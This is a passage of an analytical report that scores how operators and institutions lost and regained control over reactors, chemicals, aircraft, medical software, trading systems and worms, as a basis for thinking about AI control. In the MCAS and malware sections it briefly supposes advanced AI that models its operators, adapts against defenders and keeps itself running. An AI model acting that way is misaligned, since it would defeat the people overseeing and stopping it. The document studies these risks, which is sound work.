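The International Atomic Energy Agency's database covers roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Five reactors melted down in these three accidents, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts once, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns there, the rate is about one per 6,700. Including the smaller meltdowns at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 raises the rate to one per 2,500 if each reactor is counted, or one per 3,300 if each accident is counted.

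The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the American nuclear regulator in 1975, predicted one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate the world would have had about one by now, but it has had three major accidents. The comparison is a little unfair, because the study examined two American plants, and Chernobyl was a very different design. American reactors alone have had one major core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is too little experience to refute the prediction. But the study's method adds up the probabilities of the ways a plant can fail, so it misses failures that analysts overlook or don't take seriously, as happened with Fukushima. Regulators commonly aim for less than one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years at existing plants, and the observed rate is one and a half to four times higher than that limit.

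### The scores

Operators lost control in most of these events, and institutions generally regained it, except over the lost bombs. At Goldsboro one switch prevented a nuclear explosion, and on B-59 one man probably prevented a nuclear launch, while in 1983 there were other checks. Luck mainly affected how much harm was done. An explosion at Goldsboro could have killed a great many people, but the Air Force could still have grounded its bombers the next morning, so the verdict on institutional control would have been the same. The exception would have been an explosion mistaken for the start of an attack, one of the dangers listed in the 1959 Sandia study. The false alarms and the panic on B-59 matter for the same reason. They could have led to a nuclear war, which might have left no institution to regain control.

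| Event | Did the operator lose control? | Did institutions lose control? | Did anyone regain it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tybee bomb, 1958 | No, the crew dropped it on purpose | Yes, over that bomb | Not yet | None known |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Yes | No, though one uranium component is still in the ground | The Air Force recovered the rest | Three crew deaths |
| Submarine B-59, 1962 | No | Nearly: one officer on board stopped the captain | Within minutes | None |
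| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Yes, the warning system reported launches that had not happened | No | Within minutes | None |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | The same day | No attributable deaths, one reactor destroyed |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes, over the burning reactor | After about ten days, partly without human help | About 30 deaths within months, thousands of later cancers, a lasting exclusion zone |
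| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes, over three reactors | After about nine months; the melted fuel remains | More than 150,000 people displaced, more than 2,000 deaths linked to the evacuation |

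## Scoring the chemical industry and aviation

Nuclear accidents are rare enough to list, but the chemical industry has had far more, and no international body counts them all. Nobody can therefore give a failure rate like the one for reactor cores. The industry's largest cases still need scoring because chemicals leave the factory. Companies sell them by the tonne, armies have used them as weapons, and some remain in the air and water decades after production ended. In aviation, by contrast, a flight is over within hours, a crash is hard to hide, and several organisations publish crash totals every year.

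### The gas leak at Bhopal

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made pesticides at a plant in Bhopal, in central India. One ingredient was methyl isocyanate, a liquid that boils at about 39°C and gives off a lethal vapour. By late 1984 the pesticides were selling badly, managers had been cutting costs, and about 40 tonnes of the liquid lay in a single tank. On the night of 2 December water got into the tank and reacted with the methyl isocyanate, giving off heat that sped up the reaction. Pressure in the tank forced open a safety valve, and over about two hours most of the contents escaped and drifted across the crowded neighbourhoods beside the plant.

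The plant had defences against this. A refrigeration unit should have kept the liquid too cold to react quickly, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, but it was on standby and too small for this release. A flare tower should have burned off the rest, but workers had removed a section of the pipe leading to it. The water jets didn't reach the height where the gas came out. Unlike at Goldsboro, where one crash had disabled several barriers at once, people at Bhopal had let the barriers lapse one at a time and carried on storing the chemical.

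How the water got in is still disputed. Indian investigators attributed it to workers washing nearby pipes without a disc to seal off the tank, while Union Carbide blamed sabotage by an employee. The dispute hardly affects the score, because the defences should have coped with the water wherever it came from.

The state government eventually confirmed 3,787 deaths. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that between 7,000 and 10,000 people had died within three days, and another 15,000 over the following two decades. The figures differ so much partly because many victims were poor people who weren't listed in any register, and partly because doctors find it hard to attribute a death from lung disease to the gas years later. In 2006 the government put the number of injuries at 558,125.

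Nobody stopped the leak, and it ended only when the tank had lost most of its contents. Institutions did regain control of the remaining methyl isocyanate. Two weeks later, engineers restarted the plant to turn it into pesticide, while a large part of the city's population fled in case of another leak. The operation worked, and the factory then closed for good. But the authorities didn't burn the last of the toxic waste stored there until 2025, and the surrounding soil and groundwater are still contaminated.

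### Stopping production and undoing a release

Unlike methyl isocyanate, which breaks down quickly in water and moist air, CFCs are stable, and this was part of their appeal. American chemists developed them as refrigerants in the late 1920s to replace gases that poisoned people or caught fire. CFCs did very well by the standard of operator control, since a refrigerator that used them worked as its owner wanted and was safer than earlier ones. The harm came from gas that leaked out and drifted up to the ozone layer.

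In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their production of CFCs, but governments tightened it as the evidence grew. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and poorer ones did so by 2010 with help from a fund that rich countries paid for. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. It helped that a fairly small number of companies made CFCs and that the largest of them could sell substitutes, neither of which is true of fossil fuels.

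The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a banned compound, were falling more slowly than they should have. They traced much of the new gas to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again.

None of this removed the CFCs already in the atmosphere. A CFC-12 molecule lasts about 100 years on average before sunlight breaks it up, and the quantity decays exponentially, so half of any release is still there after about 70 years. Old refrigerators and insulating foam also continue to leak. Scientists therefore expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Governments took 13 years from the first warning to agree a treaty and another 23 to end production almost everywhere, and the ozone layer will need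 about half a century more to recover fully.

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are worse in this respect. They are a family of thousands of synthetic compounds that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that no natural process breaks down the most stable PFAS at a useful rate. 3M learned in the 1970s that these compounds were building up in its workers' blood. In 2000 it announced that it would stop making PFOS, one of the most common, and over the next two decades its concentration in Americans' blood fell by more than 85%.

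That fall is good evidence that stopping production works, but people's bodies slowly excreted the PFOS into water, adding to what was already there. Researchers have since found PFAS in rain even in Antarctica and on the Tibetan plateau. A water company can pay to filter them out of a town's drinking water, though it then has to destroy or bury the used filters, and nobody can filter them out of an ocean. Manufacturers also replaced some of the old compounds with other PFAS that are just as persistent.

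Stopping production of a chemical prevents new releases, but whatever has already escaped remains until it breaks down, and the rate depends on the compound. Governments kept control of CFC and PFAS production, in the sense that they could order companies to stop and the companies would comply, but they lost control of each tonne when it escaped. Those escapes should count as losses of control, just as the Tybee bomb counts as a lost weapon even though the United States could stop making bombs of that type. The chemical case is still a mild one, because a stable compound can only spread out or break down, whereas a released organism or program that copies itself can keep increasing after its makers stop producing it.

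### Chemical weapons and the 1993 Convention

Chemical weapons are released intentionally. A soldier who fires a gas shell at an enemy trench has full operator control of it unless the wind changes, so the dispute is over whether states can restrain one another. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but allowed countries to make and keep them, and Iraq used them on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s.

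The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, went much further by prohibiting possession, requiring members to declare and destroy their stocks, and giving an international inspectorate the right to check. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these in Kentucky in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated all declared stocks of a whole class of weapon under this kind of inspection. It probably helped that gas works poorly against troops with masks and protective suits, so armed forces lost less by giving it up than they would by giving up nuclear weapons.

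Destroying declared stockpiles does not remove weapons that a government has hidden. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, and killed between about 300 and 1,400 people. Syria joined the Convention within weeks and handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators nevertheless concluded that its air force dropped sarin in 2017, and that chlorine it dropped on the town of Douma in 2018 killed 43 people. Chlorine is especially hard to control because cities need it to purify water, so no treaty could ban it outright. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in to look for whatever it had hidden.

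Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone used a nerve agent of Soviet origin against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies responsibility. The Convention has also never done much to stop small groups. In 1995, two years before the treaty took effect, a Japanese sect made sarin and released it on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people, and the police, not weapons inspectors, broke up the group.

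The total also excludes older stocks. After the Second World War, the Allies dumped large quantities of captured German gas munitions at sea, and fishermen in the Baltic still occasionally haul up lumps of mustard agent in their nets.

### The fall in fatal air accidents

Aviation's safety record is the best evidence that people can bring a dangerous technology under much better control. Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, around the start of the jet age, and fewer than five by 1969, according to Boeing data in Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, puts the recent rate at one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021 to 2025. The later rate is about 0.18 per million, or roughly a two-hundredth of the 1959 rate, though the Boeing and IATA counts don't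 cover quite the same aircraft.

The total for a single year depends heavily on who is counting:

| Counted by | Flights covered | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency | Scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes over 5.7 tonnes | 4 | 387 |
| IATA | Commercial passenger and cargo flights by aeroplanes of 5.7 tonnes or more, including charters | 8 | 394 on board |
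| Boeing | Jets over about 27 tonnes, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union | 3 | 83, including 16 outside the aircraft |

Air India flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 241 people on board and others on the ground, accounts for most of the difference in deaths. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) excludes it because an international study group still classed its cause as unknown or undetermined. Boeing discloses this in a note, but a reader who used only its total would miss the worst crash of the year. Sources also differ on loss of control in flight, which the industry treats as a separate category. IATA recorded no such accidents in 2025, whereas ICAO attributes nearly a third of the fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to loss of control.

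Single years are also noisy. According to ICAO, fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. There were 72 deaths in 2023 (ICAO 2025). If the underlying risk produced an average of seven fatal accidents a year, chance would give four or fewer in about one year in six, and ten or more about as often. The long decline is much too large to be due to chance. Boeing finds that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between the last two decades, and that the number of fatal accidents fell by about half even though departures rose by 22%.

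### How airlines and regulators learn from crashes

Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of the decline to the technology in each new generation of aircraft. Airbus has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it is partly right, since modern jets have instruments that warn pilots about mountains and other aircraft. The way the industry decides what to fix is more unusual.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international aviation, requires the state where an accident happens to investigate it. The investigation is meant to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft take part. When an American-built jet crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Indonesian investigators led the inquiry, and the US NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* describes the American agency's support.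 A regulator can then issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every airline under its authority to make the repair or change the procedure.

Reporting reveals mistakes that didn't end in a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's. In 1976 the American regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA, so that pilots could admit errors without sending them to the body that could punish them. Airlines must also report certain failures.

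Redundancy means that a part can fail without causing a crash. An airliner can fly on one engine, and it has backup hydraulics, instruments and pilots. Certification requires designers to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and that any combination of failures that could do so is extremely improbable, by convention less than one in a billion per flight hour. The jets in Boeing's data have flown about two billion hours since 1959, which is too few to confirm such a figure for one component by counting failures. Engineers have to calculate it, as nuclear engineers calculate the chance of a core melt, and they run the same risk of overlooking a failure or misjudging how bad it would be.

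Accident investigation is also less thorough than its reputation suggests. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports the Convention requires on accidents from 2019 to 2023. African states had completed 19%, and African airlines have the highest accident rate of any region, but other regions don't consistently show the same link. The states of the former Soviet Union had the best completion rate, 81%, and a five-year accident rate nearly twice the world average. North Asian states had completed 67%, and their airlines have hardly any accidents. Finishing reports evidently isn't enough without the money, inspectors and maintenance to act on them.

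### How the 737 MAX trim system worked against its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the nose indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

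The US Federal Aviation Administration describes the faults in detail in its review (FAA, 2020). The aircraft had two of these angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Each time it acted, it moved the stabiliser by a set amount, however far the stabiliser had already moved. A pilot could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. Several of these movements together could tilt the stabiliser so far that pulling on the column could no longer raise the nose.

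On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. Its readings differed from those of the sensor on the other side by about 21 degrees. When the fault affected that evening's flight, the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. The next morning, the aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew.

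KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, describes the flight almost second by second. A stall warning began to shake the captain's control column as the nose lifted off the runway. When the crew retracted the flaps, the MCAS software pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS off for more than two minutes because it works only with the flaps up. Neither pilot could have known why it had stopped. After the crew retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times over about five minutes, and each time the crew brought it back up.

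The first officer spent much of this time searching for a checklist that might explain the warnings and then reading from it. Lion Air's pilot manuals didn't mention MCAS. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display. Boeing had discovered this earlier, concluded that it wasn't a safety problem, and scheduled the fix for a later software update.

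The captain finally asked the first officer to take over, but didn't tell him how much upward trim he had been applying. MCAS pushed the nose down for eight seconds, and the first officer corrected only a fraction of it. He was soon pulling on the column with a force of about 46 kilograms, but couldn't bring the nose back up. About a minute after the handover, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

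Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that investigators identified nine contributing factors, including the design's reliance on one sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and respond within seconds, so it classed the failure as less than catastrophic. The rule against single points of failure therefore didn't apply, and the design passed certification. During development Boeing had also roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one go. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, an international panel concluded that the FAA had delegated too much of the certification to Boeing and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Commercial pressure also contributed, as Boeing was competing with a new Airbus and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. Narayanan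 and Kapoor treat early aviation as an industry where regulation ended the race to neglect safety, but this evidence suggests the race can start again when the regulator relies on the firm it regulates.

Nine days after the crash the FAA ordered pilots to treat the problem as a runaway stabiliser, which meant cutting power to its motor and turning a wheel by hand. It also told Boeing to fix the software but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX suffered a similar sensor fault. Its captain had more than 8,000 flying hours, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, and had done a computer-based course on the new model. The crew cut the power as the order required, but the aircraft was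 flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

Authorities around the world then grounded the MAX within days, with the FAA among the last, on 13 March. The FAA allowed flights again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each high reading, and leave the pilots enough movement in the column to overcome it. Boeing also made the missing alert standard, and pilots had to train in a simulator. EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes an independent assessment by European regulators, who soon extended it to the whole flight control system because they thought much more work was needed to verify that the system was sound.

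A machine can therefore repeatedly undo its operators' actions for minutes without having goals in any rich sense. MCAS had no model of the pilots. It repeated one fixed response to one false reading, did not try another method when the captain blocked the first, and did nothing to keep itself running. These limits are the main difference between MCAS and the advanced AI systems that people worry about. The crew on the evening before the first crash switched off its motor and landed safely. The pilots who died also had that switch, but they had no explanation of what was happening, and the Ethiopian crew had no way to fly the aircraft at that speed after using it.

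### The scores

By the institutional test, control means being able to stop a technology. The least comfortable result is that regulators never lost control of the 737 MAX, because they could have grounded it after the first crash. They chose not to, and 157 more people died in a second crash. By the same test, governments controlled the production of CFCs and PFAS but not the chemicals that had already left the factory.

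| Event | Did the operator lose control? | Did institutions lose control? | Did anyone regain it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | Yes | Yes, over the leaking tank | The leak ended by itself after about two hours; engineers used up the remaining chemical within weeks | 3,787 confirmed deaths; independent estimates above 20,000 |
| CFCs | No | Not over production; yes over gas already released | Production ended almost everywhere by 2010; the gas will take decades to decay | A thinner ozone layer and more skin cancer |
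| PFAS | No | Not over production; yes over what has escaped | Not yet, except in treated drinking water and, slowly, in people's blood | Widespread contamination, with links to cancer and other disease |
| Syrian chemical attacks, 2013 to 2018 | No | Syria's government did not; other members of the Convention could not stop it | Partly, since inspectors regained access after December 2024 | About 300 to 1,400 deaths at Ghouta, and more later |
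| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Yes | No | The crew never did | 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | Yes | No | The crew never did; regulators grounded the fleet within days | 157 deaths |

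## Scoring computing: software failures and self-propagating malware

The MCAS software on the 737 MAX did what Boeing had written it to do, and software usually fails this way. Programs don't wear out as valves do, so an accident normally means that the writers overlooked some situation. People can stop most faulty programs by switching them off, once they have worked out which one is at fault. Malware, software written to harm or exploit other people's computers, can be much harder to stop if it is self-propagating, meaning it can copy and spread itself without further human action. Such a program can stay active for years after its writers lose interest in it.

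### The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) released in 1982. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper ones, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the X-ray equipment in place, it hit the patient directly. Earlier models had mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL left much of the checking on the Therac-25 to software.

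*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs a series of radiation therapy accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and went back to correct it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed her correction because she began and finished it within that time. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, while another left the beam set for X-rays. The patient should have received 180 rads of radiation, but later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The console showed an underdose and "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual didn't explain. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient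 felt a second shock. He died five months later. In April she made and corrected the same mistake with another patient, who died within three weeks.

The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. A counter in the program rolled over to zero after 255, and the program skipped its check of the turntable's position when the counter was at zero. The operator gave the command to set up the machine just as the counter rolled over. The patient, who was already terminally ill, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April.

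The Therac-25 shut off its beam within seconds during each overdose, but people took twenty months to withdraw it from routine use. The first known overdose was on 3 June 1985 in Marietta, Georgia. On 10 February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the manufacturer, AECL, to tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. By then, the eleven machines had given six massive overdoses, three of them fatal.

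AECL's confidence accounts for much of the delay. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, modified it and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns that December, the staff believed this claim and looked for another cause, even X-raying her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction could have caused the burns. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the company's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors, although safety depended almost entirely on the software. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

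AECL's older Therac-20 ran software with the same editing fault that killed two people in Texas on the Therac-25, but its independent interlock circuits kept the beam from coming on, so the fault was only a nuisance. Leveson and Turner explain that a physicist at the University of Chicago found it when he noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to practise on it. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in odd ways. This is unusually clear evidence that a barrier outside the software can contain a mistake inside it. Engineers haven't fully learned this lesson. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, reports that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them.

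### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The official account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

Knight had written new code for the computers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, and a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated a function Knight abandoned in 2003 but never deleted, so on the eighth server the setting turned that function back on. The function split each customer order into many small ones and relied on a counter to determine when to stop, but programmers had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the old code.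 The system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the old function, but nobody acted on them. When the trouble started, staff looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure to guide them and needed clear rules on when to disconnect a faulty system. The losses took the firm to "the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year it had merged with a competitor.

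Knight's staff could have ended the episode in its first minute by cutting the connection. They didn't because they were looking for a fix, and a wrong diagnosis made the problem worse. In October 2011, a different error involving test data had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, and Knight had fixed only that error.

### The flash crash of 2010

As far as the official inquiry could tell, no program malfunctioned at the start of the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the inquiry's report. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are in effect bets on the level of the stock market. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second,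 bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

By about 2:45 the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down 9.16%, according to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010). An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to where they had been. Individual shares took longer to settle. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, and the exchanges later cancelled trades like these. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the selling program kept running until 2:51, after prices had begun to recover. The crash therefore ended without anyone switching off the program that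 had helped cause it, or knowing which program it was.

Analysts still disagree about how much the one seller mattered. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These traders and the other short-term dealers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The market-data firm Nanex denies that the seller placed any orders that took whatever price was on offer, but other researchers found that about half its orders did. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty to misleading the market that day with large orders he intended to cancel.

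Regulators didn't need to settle this before acting. The SEC told Congress that within two weeks the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved more than 10% in five minutes. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, lists later reforms, including a ban on placeholder quotes as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend circuit breakers like these for AI, and in this case one of them worked faster than any person could have. It worked because the remedy was simple. A short halt gives buyers time to come back, whatever started the fall, but no similarly general remedy existed for a faulty radiotherapy machine.

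### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers that used its software. The update called for a different number of inputs than the software supplied, so the software tried to read memory it had no access to, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had a program to catch bad updates, but a flaw in that program let this one through. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, under 1% of all Windows machines, TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes. Hospitals and airlines depended on some of the computers that crashed. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies about $5.4 billion.

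Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that already had it. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could receive a correction over the network, so technicians had to go to them and delete a file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the usual number of machines were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The usual number varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was more or less complete in ten days. It would have taken much longer if the crashed machines had been able to spread the fault to others.

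### Five programs that spread by themselves

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the early internet. A court later accepted that he had wanted to show how weak the network's security was. He meant the worm to use hardly any computing power, but it copied itself onto already infected machines more often than he had expected, and they became very slow. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected at the time. When Morris saw the damage, he asked a friend to send out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Programmers at several universities found remedies within a day or two, and most sites had removed the worm within a week. Estimates of the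 cost range from $100,000 to $10 million.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, and no court has established who wrote it. Its creators seem to have wanted a large network of hijacked computers for criminal use. At its height in early 2009 it had infected between 9 and 15 million machines, although Microsoft had published a fix before it appeared. A coalition of companies and researchers took over or blocked the internet addresses from which the copies would fetch new instructions. The creators responded with a version that could look for instructions at far more addresses, and the coalition had to enlist the organisations that manage internet names in more than a hundred countries. In April 2009 the creators used some of the machines to send spam and sell fake security software, and then apparently gave up. There is no good estimate of the total damage, though one early figure was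 $9 billion.

Stuxnet had a much narrower purpose, which was to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Outside analysts think it destroyed about a thousand of them. Journalists and security researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. By September 2010 it had reached about 100,000 computers worldwide, some 60% of them in Iran. The journalist David Sanger reported that it had escaped from the plant on an engineer's laptop. Researchers who examined thousands of copies instead traced them to a few Iranian companies outside the plant, which suggests that it spread on its way into the plant. In either case, it did little harm elsewhere because its destructive part acted only on equipment configured like that at Natanz. It also stopped spreading after 24 June 2012, an end date written into its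 code.

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked people's files and demanded payment. The United States and Britain blame North Korea, which denies it. In England it led hospitals and clinics to cancel about 19,000 appointments, and the government put the health service's costs at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion, while the people behind it collected less than $200,000 in the first months. On the afternoon of the attack, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that copies tried to contact an internet address that nobody owned, and he registered it for about $11 to track the outbreak. Any copy that got an answer from the address then shut itself down, which he hadn't known would happen.

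NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. It looked like another demand for payment, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. American and British officials attribute it to Russian military intelligence and regard it as an attack on Ukraine, where it began. Staff at Chernobyl had to take radiation readings by hand, and the malware also crippled companies in dozens of other countries, including Russia. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how much of the spread beyond Ukraine the attackers expected. Most of the damage occurred within hours, and the outbreak faded once the program had spread through the networks it had entered.

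### Why the outbreaks ended

None of the five programs could learn or plan. Copies of Conficker kept trying the same few methods against computers with the fix installed, without success. WannaCry copies that reached Hutchins's address shut down as programmed, and none could recognize that this was a mistake. Once one defender found a solution, it worked against every identical copy. Biological viruses are much harder to stop this way because they mutate as they spread.

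Conficker is the best evidence for this explanation, because it did adapt for a while. Its creators studied the defenders' measures and released versions that got round them. The contest was close during those months and became one-sided when the creators stopped. Other people also soon altered WannaCry so that some copies ignored the address Hutchins had registered. People made all of these adaptations, at the speed at which people write and release software.

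Lack of adaptation isn't the only reason these programs were contained. Fixes for the weaknesses that Conficker and WannaCry used were already available when each outbreak began, and Hutchins was lucky in stopping WannaCry. Stuxnet stopped spreading on a date its developers had chosen, and NotPetya had little left to attack on the networks it had entered. Since about 1990, some viruses have also changed their own code with every copy so that security software wouldn't recognise them, but they did so by a fixed rule, and security firms learned to detect them by their behaviour instead. The record supports a modest version of the claim, that programs unable to respond to defenders were much easier to contain than they would otherwise have been, and the one whose developers did respond took longest to contain.

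### Recovery and recall

The networks recovered every time, often surprisingly quickly, which is a reason for optimism. NotPetya wrecked nearly all the computers at Maersk, the Danish shipping company that carries close to a fifth of the world's container trade, and its staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days. But they could do so only because one copy of the data that ran the company's network had survived at an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. Recovery has always depended on a machine or backup that the program hadn't reached. There has always been one so far, but none of these programs searched for every backup before doing its damage.

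Pessimists reply that nobody has been able to recall a worm after releasing it. Morris tried within hours and failed. In 2003 someone released a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's fix for the weakness Blaster had used. The traffic from this supposedly helpful worm disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. Copies also last for years. Conficker was still on about 1.7 million machines in late 2011 and about 500,000 in 2019, ten years after its authors had apparently abandoned it. In August 2018, fifteen months after the original WannaCry outbreak, a variant got into the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC with some new equipment, and the company had to halt production.

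Self-propagating malware can sometimes be recalled, at least in part. Stuxnet's creators arranged a kind of recall in advance by giving it an end date. A better example is a version of PlugX, a spying program that American prosecutors attribute to hackers working for China. Its creators made it spread on USB drives and then abandoned the server that controlled it. In 2023 the French company Sekoia took over the server's address for a few dollars and found that infected computers in more than 170 countries were still connecting to it, from about 2.5 million internet addresses over six months. PlugX included a command to delete itself. Prosecutors announced in January 2025 that the FBI, under court orders, had used that command to remove it from about 4,258 American computers. Authorities in other countries ran similar operations. The command couldn't reach offline computers or copies on unplugged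 USB drives.

Both readings are therefore correct, because institutions have always regained control of their networks but hardly anyone has regained control of a program. The remaining copies of these programs have done little harm so far, because they are mostly on neglected machines and can't do anything new. Like the CFCs already in the atmosphere, they disappear slowly, and the number of Conficker infections fell mainly as people replaced old computers.

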